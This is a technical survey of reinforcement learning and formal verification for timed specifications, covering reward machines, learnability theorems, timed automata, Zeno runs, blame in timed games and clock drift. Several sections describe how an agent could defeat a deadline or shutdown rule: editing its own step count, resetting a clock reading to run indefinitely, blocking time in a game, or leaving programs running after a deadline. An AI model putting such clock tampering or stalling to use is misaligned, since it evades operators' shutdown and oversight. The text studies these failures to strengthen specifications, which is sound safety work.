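In the first row, 500 environment states, 6 machine states and 17 clock values give 51,000 combinations. The agent met only about 2 percent of them, and in the largest product it met about one in 8,000. Roy and colleagues explain that most combinations are unreachable from the start, so an algorithm that learns from samples never encounters them. This is good evidence that clocks do not make learning impractical in small environments. However, Taxi has only 500 states, and these experiments used tables, not neural networks.

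Roy and colleagues also generated counterfactual experiences here by varying the clock value and the wait, which helped agents earn clearly higher returns and finish their episodes sooner. The corner-point abstraction often did better than the digital clock when the task required long waits. As a baseline for the timed versions, they used an ordinary reward machine, which offers no choice of waits.

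Another experiment compared two ways of rewarding the same task. The taxi had to pick up the passenger after at least 12 units of time, reach the green zone within the next 15, and drop the passenger off within 15 more. The agent failed to learn the task reliably with a pass/fail monitor, which gave a reward of 1 for completing the whole task and 0 otherwise. It learned to complete the task when it received intermediate rewards for meeting each time limit.

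The likely reason is that an agent exploring at random almost never meets all three limits, so the monitor almost never gives a reward. Translating a formula directly into a reward of 1 or 0 has this weakness even when the translation is logically correct. But intermediate rewards change what the agent maximizes. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for delivering the report on time and another 1 for then switching off on time. One policy always delivers on time but switches off on time in only 30 percent of runs, so its expected reward is 1.3. Another delivers on time in 60 percent of runs and then always switches off on time, so its expected reward is 1.2. The first policy has the higher expected reward, although it meets both limits half as often.

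Potential-based shaping, which Toro Icarte and colleagues use, avoids this. It adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward for moving from machine state u to u′, where Φ(u) is a number for how much progress state u represents. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such additions never change which policies are optimal, a guarantee that freely chosen intermediate rewards lack.

### Successors in 2026

*Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines time windows with limit-deterministic Büchi automata. In the first test, a simulated robot on a 5 × 5 grid learns to visit cell a between steps 5 and 10 and then cell b between steps 15 and 20. A harder test uses a 10 × 10 grid and windows of 10 to 15 and 25 to 30. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and the robot observes its true position with probability 0.9.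 The learned policy met both windows in about 90 percent of trials, and the rest failed because of random errors in movement and sensing. Building the time limit into the product makes the agent maximize its chance of meeting the limit, but that chance can still be well below 1.

The formula in the first test doesn't match the task. Wang and colleagues write it, in the notation above, as G F[5,10] a ∧ G F[15,20] b. Under the semantics they define, G F[5,10] a means that *every* step has a visit to a between 5 and 10 steps after it. The robot would have to return to a at least once in any six consecutive steps, and a visit at step 2 would be harmless. Their automaton instead moves to a failure state if the robot arrives early. Because training depends on the automaton, the robot learned the task that Wang and colleagues describe in words. Someone who later checked the robot against the formula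 would be checking a different requirement.

Wang and colleagues also note that their design is limited by its use of a single global clock for all the windows, which makes it hard to express limits that start at different events. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) address this case in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*. Signal temporal logic replaces atomic propositions with inequalities about measured quantities, such as "the cart is more than 3 units to the right". Their machines keep a list, and each event that starts a time limit adds an entry with its own clock. The list holds at most 50 entries in the experiments. If it is full, the machine treats any new obligation as failed, so an overflow reduces the agent's reward but can't make a violation look like success.

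They tested the machines in five simulated control environments, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a robotic hand. The agent had to reach a region on one side and then one on the other, while staying within safe limits. In a harder version, the agent also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit to either region. The comparison agents had no reward machine. For memory, they had either the last 5, 50 or 500 observations or a recurrent neural network, and their reward was a score of how strongly the run satisfied the formula. Adding the deadline reduced their performance substantially, while agents with the new machines still satisfied the formula in all or nearly all runs. The two groups differed in both memory and reward, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The results still suggest agents have difficulty learning a deadline from raw history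 alone.

### Who updates the clock

In all these experiments, time is tracked outside the agent's control. In Roy and colleagues' machines, each clock advances by exactly d + 1 after every decision, unless a transition resets it, and no action in Taxi or Frozen Lake writes to it. The agent can choose how long to wait but cannot change how much waiting the clock records. The training program substitutes other clock values when it generates counterfactual experiences, but the agent cannot. In Bozkurt and colleagues' model, the environment supplies the elapsed time with each observation. Agents in these settings can satisfy a guard only by acting at the right time, so the absence of clock tampering is no evidence about what they would do if they could tamper.

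Q-learning itself does not discourage tampering. If the agent that can edit its own step count is about to reach the limit with the report unfinished, every ordinary action leads to failure and is worth 0. If the edit takes one step and leads to a state of value v, from which the agent can still deliver on time, the edit is worth 0.9v. Once the agent has tried the edit a few times, the edit will have a higher value in its table than every other action.

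## Theorems on what can be learned, and on what happens after the deadline

Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if training never stops, but training always stops, so a designer needs a guarantee about the policy the agent has by then. The standard guarantee is called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). The designer chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. The probability must be at least 1 − δ that, after N sampled steps, the agent has a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, at least nine training runs in ten should end with a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within 5 percentage points of the best possible.

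N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula has such a guarantee, with N growing only polynomially, if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of initial steps settles its truth.

### Two worlds that look the same

The proof that other formulas have no guarantee uses a pair of MDPs. Both have a starting state g, a goal state h and a dead end q, and the agent cannot leave h or q. In the first MDP, action a₁ takes the agent from g to h with probability p, and action a₂ takes it from g to q with probability p. Either action otherwise leaves the agent in g. In the second MDP, the actions swap roles. The formula is F h, "eventually reach h".

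An agent that always chooses the right action reaches h with probability 1, however small p is, and one that always chooses the wrong action never reaches it. To learn which action is right, the agent must leave g at least once during training, and the chance of this within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million and training lasts 10,000 steps, the agent leaves g in at most about 1 percent of training runs. In the rest, its data would look the same in either world, so it can only guess, and the right action in one world is the wrong one in the other. Mixing the two actions doesn't help, because any policy's success probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1.

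The agent sees no exit from g in N steps with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and then guesses wrong half the time. To keep the probability of this error at most δ, N must be at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p). With δ = 0.1, that is about 1.6 million steps if p is one in a million, and 1.6 billion if p is one in a billion. A designer who does not know p can't choose an N that is certain to be enough.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary. For each one, some trace repeats a pattern for ever and gets one verdict, but a departure from the pattern after any number of repetitions can reverse that verdict. For the shutdown rule G(*request* → F≤3 *off*), the pattern is a step without a request, and the departure is a request that the agent ignores.

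Suppose the reporting agent has two standby modes, one of them faulty. At each step in the faulty mode, there is a probability p that a request arrives and the agent cannot switch off. The agent satisfies the shutdown rule with probability 1 if it always uses the sound mode and 0 if it always uses the faulty one. No fixed amount of training is certain to reveal which mode is faulty.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications. They trace the problem to a lack of robustness. An agent that learns from samples can only estimate the transition probabilities, and for a rule such as "always stay in a safe state", an arbitrarily small error can change which policy looks best. In their example, the policy that looks best under slightly wrong estimates satisfies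 the rule with probability 0 in the real environment, while another policy satisfies it with probability 1. Discounted rewards are robust in this sense, because small enough errors cause only small losses.

Yang and colleagues also observed this effect when they ran several published algorithms on the two-world problem with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The algorithms found near-optimal policies given enough samples, but the number they needed rose steeply as p fell.

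### Why a deadline makes learning possible

If F≤100 h replaces F h, the agent has 100 steps to reach the goal. When p is one in a million, even the right action succeeds with a probability of only about 0.0001. A wrong guess therefore lowers the probability of success by at most about 0.0001, far less than any ε a designer is likely to choose. The table compares three values of p for an agent that trains for 10,000 steps.

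| p | Chance that training reveals the right action | Cost of a wrong guess, no deadline | Cost of a wrong guess, 100-step deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 |

When there is a deadline, transitions too rare for the agent to discover have little effect. Yang and colleagues prove this half of the theorem by turning a finitary formula into an ordinary reward problem with a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms already exist.

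The shutdown rule therefore has no guarantee, but its one-episode version G≤19(*request* → F≤3 *off*) does. In the standby example with p equal to one in a million, choosing the faulty mode lowers the probability of satisfying the one-episode version by at most 20 in a million.

But the fault remains, and if the operator runs 50,000 episodes of 20 steps in the faulty mode, the agent has about a 63 percent chance of ignoring at least one request. A designer who cares about the whole deployment should choose ε based on the number of episodes, and a smaller ε requires more training.

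Without a deadline, an agent can still learn an optimal policy for any LTL formula in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le et al., 2024) proves this by showing that a reward machine can represent any LTL objective if the agent maximises its average reward per step and the machine may depend on the states and actions of the MDP. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) gives a more direct method for formulas like F h, to which other LTL objectives can be reduced. At stage k, its algorithm assumes that every transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, and sets both its error tolerance and its allowed chance of failure to 1/2ᵏ. With probability 1, every policy it produces from some stage onward is optimal.

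In the two-world problem with p equal to one in a million, the assumption first becomes true at stage 20, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A designer who doesn't know p can't tell whether stage 12 is late enough. Palasamudram and colleagues use the critical stage only in their proof, and the algorithm gives no signal when it reaches that stage.

### Random deadlines and discounted formulas

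Researchers have also looked for objectives that keep the operators of LTL but can be learned from finite samples. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) proposed geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator has a fixed probability of expiring at every step. "Eventually *off*" then means that *off* must become true before the operator expires, and "always safe" means that nothing unsafe happens before it expires. If "always" expires with probability 0.01 per step, it lasts about 100 steps on average. The faulty standby mode then satisfies the rule with probability about 0.01/(0.01 + p), or 0.9999, so once again, choosing the wrong mode lowers this probability by only about 0.0001.

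Operators in geometric LTL expire at random, so they need no states for counting steps, but the designer gives up the exact deadline. Suppose the designer wants the agent to switch off within 3 steps of a request, and the "eventually" in the shutdown rule expires with probability 1/4 per step, which gives an average window of 4 steps. An agent that switches off after 3 steps meets the limit but succeeds with probability 0.75³, or 0.42. An agent that takes 10 steps still succeeds with probability 0.06. Switching off sooner always raises the score, which is useful, but the score doesn't show whether the agent met the limit.

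In discounted LTL, a formula has a value between 0 and 1 on each trace. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) gives each temporal operator a discount factor λ below 1. "Eventually a" is worth λⁿ if a first becomes true at position n, and "always a" is worth 1 − λⁿ if a first becomes false at position n. Alur, Bastani and colleagues prove that a PAC algorithm exists. It chooses T large enough that events after step T can change the value by at most ε, then solves the problem for T steps. With λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, T is 459.

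The drawback of discounting is that a high value no longer means the agent obeyed the rule. With λ = 0.99, a trace that first breaks an "always" rule at step 1,000 has a value of 0.99996. Discounting can also hide a mistake in the specification. In ordinary LTL, no trace satisfies "always work, and eventually stop working", and a checker can report the contradiction. In discounted LTL, the value of a conjunction is the smaller of the values of its parts, so with λ = 0.99 the best trace has a value of about 0.5, and in it the agent works for 69 steps and then stops. A designer who wrote this formula by accident would get an agent that stops at a time nobody chose. If operators in the same formula have different discount factors, the optimal policy may need unlimited memory. With a single discount factor, a reward machine can represent the formula and finite memory is enough.

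Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable if one ignores computing time. An objective is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is a number H such that any two traces with the same first H positions have values within ε of each other. If a program can compute the objective's value to any desired accuracy, a program can also compute a suitable H, and the learning algorithm needs only finitely many computation steps. Finitary formulas are uniformly continuous because, for some fixed H, the first H positions of a trace determine the formula's value exactly. Objectives given by geometric LTL or by reward machines with discounting are also uniformly continuous.

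The condition covers methods that approximate an LTL formula with an adjustable parameter, such as Hahn and colleagues' ζ, as long as the designer fixes the parameter. The guarantee then applies to the approximation, not the formula. In the earlier example with ζ = 0.99, the approximation ranked a policy that was certain to break the shutdown rule above one that kept it 90 percent of the time. A PAC algorithm for that approximation would reliably find a policy that scores well under the wrong ranking.

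H can also be much larger than the average life of an operator. For a geometric formula with one operator that expires with probability 0.01 per step, the proof gives an H of about 460 for ε = 0.01. With two such operators, H is about 46,000, because the proof relies on both expiring at the same step. But every objective that meets the condition has some H after which nothing can change its value by more than ε, so a violation of an "always" rule late enough in the trace barely lowers the objective's value.

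### The cost of a deadline

For a finitary formula, nothing that happens after the first H positions makes any difference at all. Let u stand for a possible sequence of the first H labels, and let v(u) be 1 if traces that begin with u satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise. The probability that policy π satisfies the formula is

Σ P(u | π) · v(u),

where the sum is over all sequences u of length H. No later event appears in this expression. Two policies that produce the same first H labels with the same probabilities have the same value, even if one of them causes serious harm at position H + 1. If a harmful policy is slightly more likely to satisfy the formula, it ranks higher, whatever it causes later.

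Suppose the reporting agent must deliver the report by position 10 and be off at position 20, so that H = 21. It has two plans:

- In the clean plan, the agent sends the report once and leaves nothing running. The mail server occasionally loses a message, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.95.
- In the retry plan, the agent also starts a separate program that keeps resending the report until the client confirms receipt. This plan succeeds with probability 0.97. The client never sends a confirmation that the program recognises, so the program goes on emailing the client for months.

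The agent itself is off at position 20 under both plans. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula chooses the retry plan, which has the higher value. If the designer thinks the months of email are as bad as a 10-percentage-point lower chance of delivery, the retry plan is worth only 0.87 to them, and the clean plan is better. Any penalty above 0.02 for the emails would reverse the ranking, but the formula doesn't penalise later events.

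Discounting weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for delivery and −1 for a single harmful event at step n, with γ = 0.99, and that the retry plan always causes the event. If we ignore the small discount on the delivery, the retry plan gains 0.02 and loses 0.99ⁿ. The clean plan is better if the event comes before about step 390. If it comes later, the agent accepts a harm as large as the value of the report in exchange for a 2-point gain in reliability.

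Here the agent influences what happens after the deadline without trying to evade the rules. This can happen even if the agent doesn't value or predict the later emails, as long as it finds that the retry program improves delivery.

### Forbidding later effects

One repair is to check at the deadline whether any program that the agent started is still running. The designer can add a proposition *running*, true when one is, and require it to be false at position 20. The retry plan now violates the formula, which is still finitary, so the learning guarantee still holds. Such checks are worth including where possible, but they work only for effects whose causes the labelling function can detect by the deadline. It may miss an email waiting on another company's server, or a misleading sentence in the report that the client will act on next month.

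The more ambitious repair adds "no effects after position 20" to the formula, which forbids later effects directly. This requires a proposition *effect* and a definition of when it is true. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) examines the general problem for robots and gives conditions under which propositions grounded in a robot's interactions with its environment are sufficient to express a task. The reporting agent's effects may occur in a client's office, where the agent's operator has no sensors to detect them.

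The proposition also has to separate wanted effects from unwanted ones. The client will read the report after position 20 and perhaps make a decision because of it, which is why the designer wanted a report. If every consequence counts as an effect, the agent can satisfy the new rule only by delivering a report that nobody uses.

LTL formulas may also fail to distinguish effects the agent caused from those it did not. Suppose the client cancels a contract at position 40, either because of the unwanted emails or because the client had already decided to cancel. If the labels record only the emails and the cancellation, both cases can produce the same trace, so every LTL formula gives them the same verdict. Establishing that the agent caused the cancellation requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but an LTL formula describes one trace at a time. The labelling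 function would have to make the comparison, using a model of the world without the agent's action. Experiments have measured how well penalties based on such comparisons work.

Using an *effect* proposition would bring back the learning problem, even if the proposition were perfect. "No effects after position 20" has no end date, so it is a safety formula, not a finitary one. If the agent can end the session in two ways, and one of them leaves behind a program with a one-in-a-million chance per step of becoming active, the agent faces the same two-world problem as before. A designer can restore the guarantee by forbidding effects only up to position 1,000, but the formula then allows an effect at position 1,001. Each training run must also last about 48 times as long as before, although the agent acts only during the first 20 steps.

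### What the theorems imply for trained systems

The negative half of the learnability theorem rules out any algorithm with a guarantee that covers every environment, but an agent may still learn the shutdown rule well in a particular one. If the designer knows that no relevant transition has a probability below 0.001, about 1,600 samples are enough in the two-world problem with δ = 0.1. Without such knowledge, good results in training cannot establish that the agent will keep an unbounded rule for ever, though the theorem gives no reason to expect that the agent will break it.

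The positive half is also weaker in practice than it sounds. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states a classical lower bound for learning over H steps. In the worst case, the number of samples is at least of the order of

min(Aᴴ, |Π|, |X|·A) / ε²,

where A is the number of actions, |Π| the number of policies under consideration and |X| the number of states. With 10 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, this is about 10²² samples, unless the set of states or policies is small. For an agent whose state includes all the text it has read, neither set is small. Large systems do learn useful behaviour, but they do so because their environments are far from the worst case, and a PAC theorem for finitary formulas doesn't explain their success or certify a particular trained model.

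The argument about later effects applies more widely, because it holds in any environment rather than only in a specially constructed one. Under any training method that uses only the formula's verdicts, two runs with the same first H labels receive the same feedback, so training cannot directly discourage an effect that appears only afterwards. The agent may still avoid such effects, either because the clean plan happens to be more reliable or because the agent is built on a language model whose earlier training makes it avoid leaving programs running. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained agents choose something like the retry plan.

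All of these results also assume that H counts environment steps, not readings of a clock that the agent can slow down or stop.

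## Formal models in which a system can stop or slow the clock

Unlike a step counter, a clock that measures seconds may not advance each time the agent acts. In a mathematical model, an agent can take infinitely many steps before a deadline arrives, and a checker may then report that the agent never missed the deadline. Researchers in formal verification have worked on this problem since the early 1990s, mostly using timed automata.

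*A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) defines a timed automaton as a finite automaton with real-valued clocks and the same kind of guards and resets as a timed reward machine, but no rewards. Later versions add invariants, which are conditions on the clocks that must stay true while the automaton remains in a given location (discrete state). For example, the invariant x ≤ 10 in the location *working* means that the automaton must leave *working* before x exceeds 10.

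A model with real-valued clocks has infinitely many states, but a program can still check it. If guards compare clocks only with whole numbers, two states in the same location behave alike when they agree on the whole parts of the clocks, the order of the fractional parts, and which fractional parts are zero. Alur and Dill group such states into regions. There are finitely many regions because a clock's exact value stops mattering once it exceeds the largest constant in the guards.

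### Zeno runs and timelocks

Suppose the reporting agent has 10 seconds to deliver its report, and the designer writes this as the invariant x ≤ 10 in *working*. The agent acts at times 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on, each time using half the remaining time. After n actions the time is 10(1 − 1/2ⁿ), which is always less than 10. The invariant holds throughout this infinite run, but the agent never delivers the report, because the invariant doesn't force delivery until time 10 and the run never reaches it.

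A physical computer can't do this for long, because fewer than 10 picoseconds remain after 40 actions. A simulation in which the agent chooses the length of each time step is limited only by the precision of its numbers.

*Timed Games with Bounded Window Parity Objectives* (Main, Randour and Sproston, 2022) calls an infinite run time-convergent if its total elapsed time is bounded, and Zeno if it also contains infinitely many actions. A time-convergent run need not contain any actions, since an automaton can wait for half a second, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on forever. Nearly every timed automaton has time-convergent runs, so checkers usually ignore them, and designers are not required to remove them. Alur and Dill's definition excludes them by requiring the times of events to increase and eventually pass every bound.

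A timelock is a more serious fault. Suppose the agent must be off within 3 seconds of a shutdown request, but needs 5 seconds to save its draft before it can switch off. Three seconds after the request, the invariant allows no more time to pass, but the guard on switching off requires 2 more seconds. In the Zeno run, the agent could have taken a longer step at any point, but in a timelock no action lets time advance.

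The agent in the model never shuts down after a request. But if a checker searches the model for a state in which the agent is still on more than 3 seconds after a request, it finds none, because no run reaches that time. The designer may then wrongly conclude that the agent always shuts down in time. Similarly, a program can avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever.

### Showing that time can always continue

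Abadi and Lamport express a deadline as a restriction on the steps that advance their time variable, *now*. For the reporting agent, the rule would be that no step may advance *now* past 10 while the report is undelivered. They acknowledge that a program described in this way "implements" its deadlines by stopping time, which they call "an apparent absurdity". They answer that a specification describes only what happens, not how to bring it about. The formula means only that the report is delivered before *now* passes 10.

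This reading is harmless as long as the deadline can be met, so the designer has to show that it can. Abadi and Lamport call a safety specification nonZeno if every finite run that satisfies it can be extended to an infinite run that also satisfies it and in which *now* grows without bound. The shutdown example fails this test because no run that contains a request can continue past the third second.

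Adding the requirement that time grows without bound does not help. Time cannot grow without bound after a request, so only runs in which the operator never sends one satisfy the enlarged specification, and the shutdown rule is vacuously true in those runs. Abadi and Lamport's own example is a message queue whose minimum sending delay is longer than its maximum. With the added requirement, the queue's specification forbids anyone to put a message into it.

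The test is a special case of machine closure. Let Π be a safety property and L any other property. The pair (Π, L) is machine closed if every finite run that satisfies Π can continue as an infinite run that satisfies both. A specification Π is nonZeno exactly when (Π, NZ) is machine closed, where NZ is the property that *now* eventually exceeds every number.

Machine closure rules out hidden restrictions, such as the one that forbids requests. It also simplifies proofs, because when (Π, L) is machine closed, every safety property that follows from Π and L together follows from Π alone. Deadlines are safety properties, so a designer who has shown that a specification is nonZeno can prove its deadlines without a separate argument about the progress of time.

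Abadi and Lamport also prove a theorem that often makes the test easy. It covers specifications that set minimum and maximum delays on individual actions, measured from when the action becomes possible. Roughly, such a specification is nonZeno if all the delays are positive and no maximum delay is shorter than the minimum delay of an action that is possible at the same time. The theorem does not apply to the shutdown example, which has a minimum of 5 seconds and a maximum of 3 for the same action. It would apply if saving the draft took 2 seconds.

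For other specifications, *Real-Time Model Checking is Really Simple* (Lamport, 2005) gives a method that works with an ordinary model checker. An action called Tick adds 1 to *now*. The designer finds a time λ after which the system shows no new behaviour, then checks that from every reachable state with *now* ≤ λ the system can reach a state with *now* ≥ λ + 1.

To save memory, a checker can treat states that differ only in absolute time as the same state. Lamport warns that a run in which time advances can then be equivalent to one in which time stands still, so such a checker cannot establish that a specification is nonZeno.

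A nonZeno specification may still permit Zeno runs, because the definition requires only that time *can* continue from every point. The agent that acts at 5, 7.5 and 8.75 seconds could deliver its report and let time continue at any point, so its specification may well be nonZeno. If the agent benefits from never reaching the deadline, the designer needs a model that also records who stopped the clock.

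### Who is to blame when time stops

de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2003), in *The Element of Surprise in Timed Games*, model this as a game between two players, such as a controller and its environment. In each round, both players simultaneously propose a delay and an action, which may be simply to wait. The game carries out the proposal with the shorter delay. If the delays are equal, either proposal may be carried out. Because the players choose at the same time, neither can see the other's move coming and get in just before it.

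Each player has a goal Φ, which is a set of runs. The rules for winning use two more sets of runs:

- *td* (time divergence) is the set of runs in which the delays add up to infinity;
- *Blamelessᵢ* is the set of runs in which the game carries out player i's proposals only finitely many times.

Player i wins if it has a strategy that guarantees a run in

(td ∩ Φ) ∪ (Blamelessᵢ \ td),

whatever the other player does. The backslash means "but not in". If time diverges, player i must achieve its goal, and if time does not diverge, player i must not be responsible. The agent that keeps halving the remaining time loses under this rule, because time converges and the game carries out infinitely many of the agent's proposals.

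De Alfaro and colleagues describe three earlier versions of the condition that do not work in their setting. A small game shows why. An operator wants the agent to be off eventually, and the agent wants to stay on forever. The operator has a console with a clock x that starts at 0. When x reaches 1, the operator must press either "continue" or "switch off", and both buttons reset x. After switching the agent off, the operator keeps pressing "continue" once a second. The agent can only wait, but it may propose any delay, including 0.

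| Condition for player i to win | Operator wins? | Agent wins? |
|---|---|---|
| td ∩ Φ | no | no |
| Φ ∩ (td ∪ Blamelessᵢ) | no | no |
| (td ∩ Φ) ∪ Blamelessᵢ | yes | yes |
| (td ∩ Φ) ∪ (Blamelessᵢ \ td) | yes | no |

Under the conditions in the first two rows, the agent can defeat the operator by always proposing a delay of 0. The clock stays at 0, so the operator never gets to press a button. Both conditions are too strict on the operator, who must switch the agent off even if the agent stops time. The second condition works if the goal is a safety property, such as never entering a forbidden state, because stopping time cannot cause a violation.

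The third condition lets both players win, although their goals contradict each other. The operator plans to press "switch off" when x reaches 1. If the agent lets time pass, the operator achieves its goal, and if the agent blocks time, the operator is blameless. But the agent can always propose a delay of 2 seconds. The operator's proposal is then always shorter, so the agent is blameless too and also wins, even though it has been off since the first second.

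The last condition corrects this by counting blamelessness only when time fails to diverge. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that two players with opposite goals cannot then both win. Neither wins if they take turns proposing a delay of 0, because time stops and both are to blame.

*Timed Parity Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Prabhu, 2010) uses the same condition and solves such games faster by reducing them to finite turn-based games. The general problem remains hard, because it is complete for exponential time.

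Geeraerts, Herbreteau and colleagues (2025) found that the condition can also result in a player being blamed unfairly. Suppose a controller has to wait for its environment to choose between two events, one of which must occur within a second. The controller has no action of its own in the meantime, but it must still propose delays, and these have to add up to less than a second. The environment can always propose a longer delay, so the game carries out the controller's shorter one every time. Time converges, the controller is blamed, and the environment wins without choosing either event.

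Geeraerts and colleagues let a player with no available action make no proposal. The environment must then choose an event or take the blame. They also introduce "lazy blame", under which a player is not blamed for a wait long enough to leave the current clock region. Lazy blame lets an algorithm process large sets of clock values together, where the original rule would have split them into many small pieces.

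The result is the first implementation for timed games with general long-run goals. In tests on artificial examples, running time grew exponentially with the number of clocks. On one family of games, it grew only linearly with the number of transitions. Deciding whether an agent can win by stalling is therefore feasible for small models but may still be infeasible for models with dozens of clocks.

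### Clocks that drift

All of these models assume perfect clocks. Real clocks run slightly fast or slow, and a small error can matter a lot if it accumulates. Suppose the agent may edit a set of files during the first 40 minutes of every hour by its own clock, and staff edit the same files from minute 45 to minute 55 by the office clock. If both clocks are perfect and start together, the agent and the staff never edit at the same time.

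If each clock is wrong by up to one part in 100,000, in opposite directions, they can move apart by 2 minutes in every 100,000. The 5-minute gap can then disappear after 250,000 minutes, or about 174 days. More accurate clocks only postpone the overlap, to almost five years if the error is one part in a million. Any drift at all therefore makes reachable an unsafe state that is unreachable with no drift.

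Puri showed in 1998 that the standard analysis of timed automata can give the wrong answer when clocks drift, and gave an algorithm for finding the states reachable under every positive drift, however small. In *Robust Safety of Timed Automata*, De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues extend this to imprecise guards. Their model lets each clock advance at any rate between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and widens each guard a ≤ x ≤ b to a − Δ ≤ x ≤ b + Δ. They ask whether there are positive values of ε and Δ for which the automaton never enters a bad state.

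De Wulf and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always decide whether a system tolerates some positive amount of clock imprecision. In the limit of very small errors, drifting clocks and widened guards make the same states reachable. If none of these states is bad, some positive amount of imprecision is safe. If one is bad, as in the file-editing example, no improvement in the clocks will make the system safe, and the designer has to change the system, for instance by synchronising the two clocks every day. De Wulf and colleagues note that their algorithm is not usable in practice because it has to construct all the regions.

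Checking a model with widened guards can also show that the system is safe on real hardware. De Wulf and colleagues describe a controller that repeatedly reads a digital clock, evaluates its guards and takes a transition. Suppose each round of this loop takes at most L and the clock updates at least every P. Ignoring clock drift, a system that is safe with guards widened by more than 3L + 4P is then also safe on the hardware. For a loop of 10 milliseconds and a clock that updates every millisecond, the designer should check the system with guards widened by more than 34 milliseconds. An agent that has learned to act at the edge of its time window will often fail this check.

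The problem is easier for systems with a finite lifetime. *The Surprising Robustness of (Closed) Timed Automata against Clock-Drift* shows that the standard analysis is exact for systems that run for an arbitrary but finite number of steps, if all clock conditions use ≤ and ≥ rather than strict inequalities. For any number of steps, there is then some positive drift that is safe. The file-editing schedule, for example, is safe for 100 hours if each clock is wrong by less than about 0.04 percent. Puri's algorithm cannot handle strict inequalities, so *Dynamical properties of timed automata revisited* gives a new algorithm for them.

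Small timing errors can also defeat a strategy that wins the timed game. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, a controller must alternate between two locations forever. At most 1 unit of time may pass between visits to the first, and more than 1 unit must pass between visits to the second. The time from each visit to the second location until the next visit to the first therefore shrinks in every cycle. With exact timing, the controller can shrink this gap by less each time so that it never reaches zero. If the timing of each action is uncertain by a fixed amount, the gap can shrink by at least that amount in every cycle. With an uncertainty of 0.01, a gap of 0.5 can reach zero within 50 cycles.

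Delays between a command and its effect have similar consequences. Larsen and Zimmermann (2025), in *You May Delay, but Time Will Not*, describe a box on a conveyor belt that spends 8 to 10 seconds at each station. A piston must push the box off at the last station, and the available commands to the piston take 13 or 22 seconds to act. The box is certain to be at the piston between 20 and 24 seconds after it reaches the drill, two stations earlier, so a 22-second command sent when it reaches the drill works. If the box can spend anywhere from 6 to 10 seconds at each station, it might leave the piston as early as 18 seconds after reaching the drill or arrive there as late as 20 seconds after, so no strategy is certain to succeed.

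In some games, commands take effect after a delay. Larsen and Zimmermann prove that no algorithm can solve all such games if the number of pending commands is unlimited, but that one can if the number is limited. An operator's shutdown command also takes time to take effect, so a proof that treats it as immediate may not apply to the real system.

### True time and the clock reading

Clock drift causes an error of limited size. If an agent switches off when its clock reads 10 seconds, and the clock is at most 1 percent slow, the agent switches off after at most about 10.1 seconds of true time. If the agent can change the reading, the error has no such limit. A model of this case needs separate variables for true time and the clock reading.

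The following model uses Lamport's method. The variable *now* is true time, *reading* is the number on the clock, and *on* is true while the agent is running. At the start, the agent is on and both numbers are 0. Three actions are possible:

- Tick adds 1 to both *now* and *reading*, but cannot occur while the agent is on and *reading* is 10;
- Stop switches the agent off for good, and can occur at any time while it is on;
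- Set back changes *reading* to 0, and can occur at any time while the agent is on.

The deadline can be written as a reading rule, G(*on* → *reading* ≤ 10), which limits the number on the clock, or as a true-time rule, G(*on* → *now* ≤ 10), which limits how long the agent actually runs.

| Model | Reading rule | True-time rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tick and Stop only | true | true |
| Tick, Stop and Set back | true | false |

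Without Set back, the two variables are equal in every reachable state, so the two rules mean the same thing. With Set back, a checker finds a violation of the true-time rule after 12 steps. One Tick takes both variables to 1, Set back returns *reading* to 0, and ten more Ticks bring *reading* to 10 and *now* to 11, with the agent still on. If the agent uses Set back whenever the reading reaches 10, it can run for ever without breaking the reading rule.

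None of the earlier safeguards detects this. The model is nonZeno, because true time can continue from every state. In the game of de Alfaro and colleagues, the agent would not lose for blocking time, since time diverges, and it would lose only if the goal mentions true time. The drift analysis does not help either, because it assumes that every clock advances at nearly the right rate.

A model with only one time variable cannot represent a system that stops or slows its clock. Alur and Dill require times to increase, and in Abadi and Lamport's specifications *now* never decreases. In their automata, de Alfaro and colleagues measure time since the start with a clock that no transition can reset. Main and colleagues also assume such a clock when they prove that a player with finite memory can guarantee responses within some time bound. These assumptions are reasonable for physical time, but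 when the designer uses the same variable for a counter in a file, they become assumptions about what the agent does to that counter.

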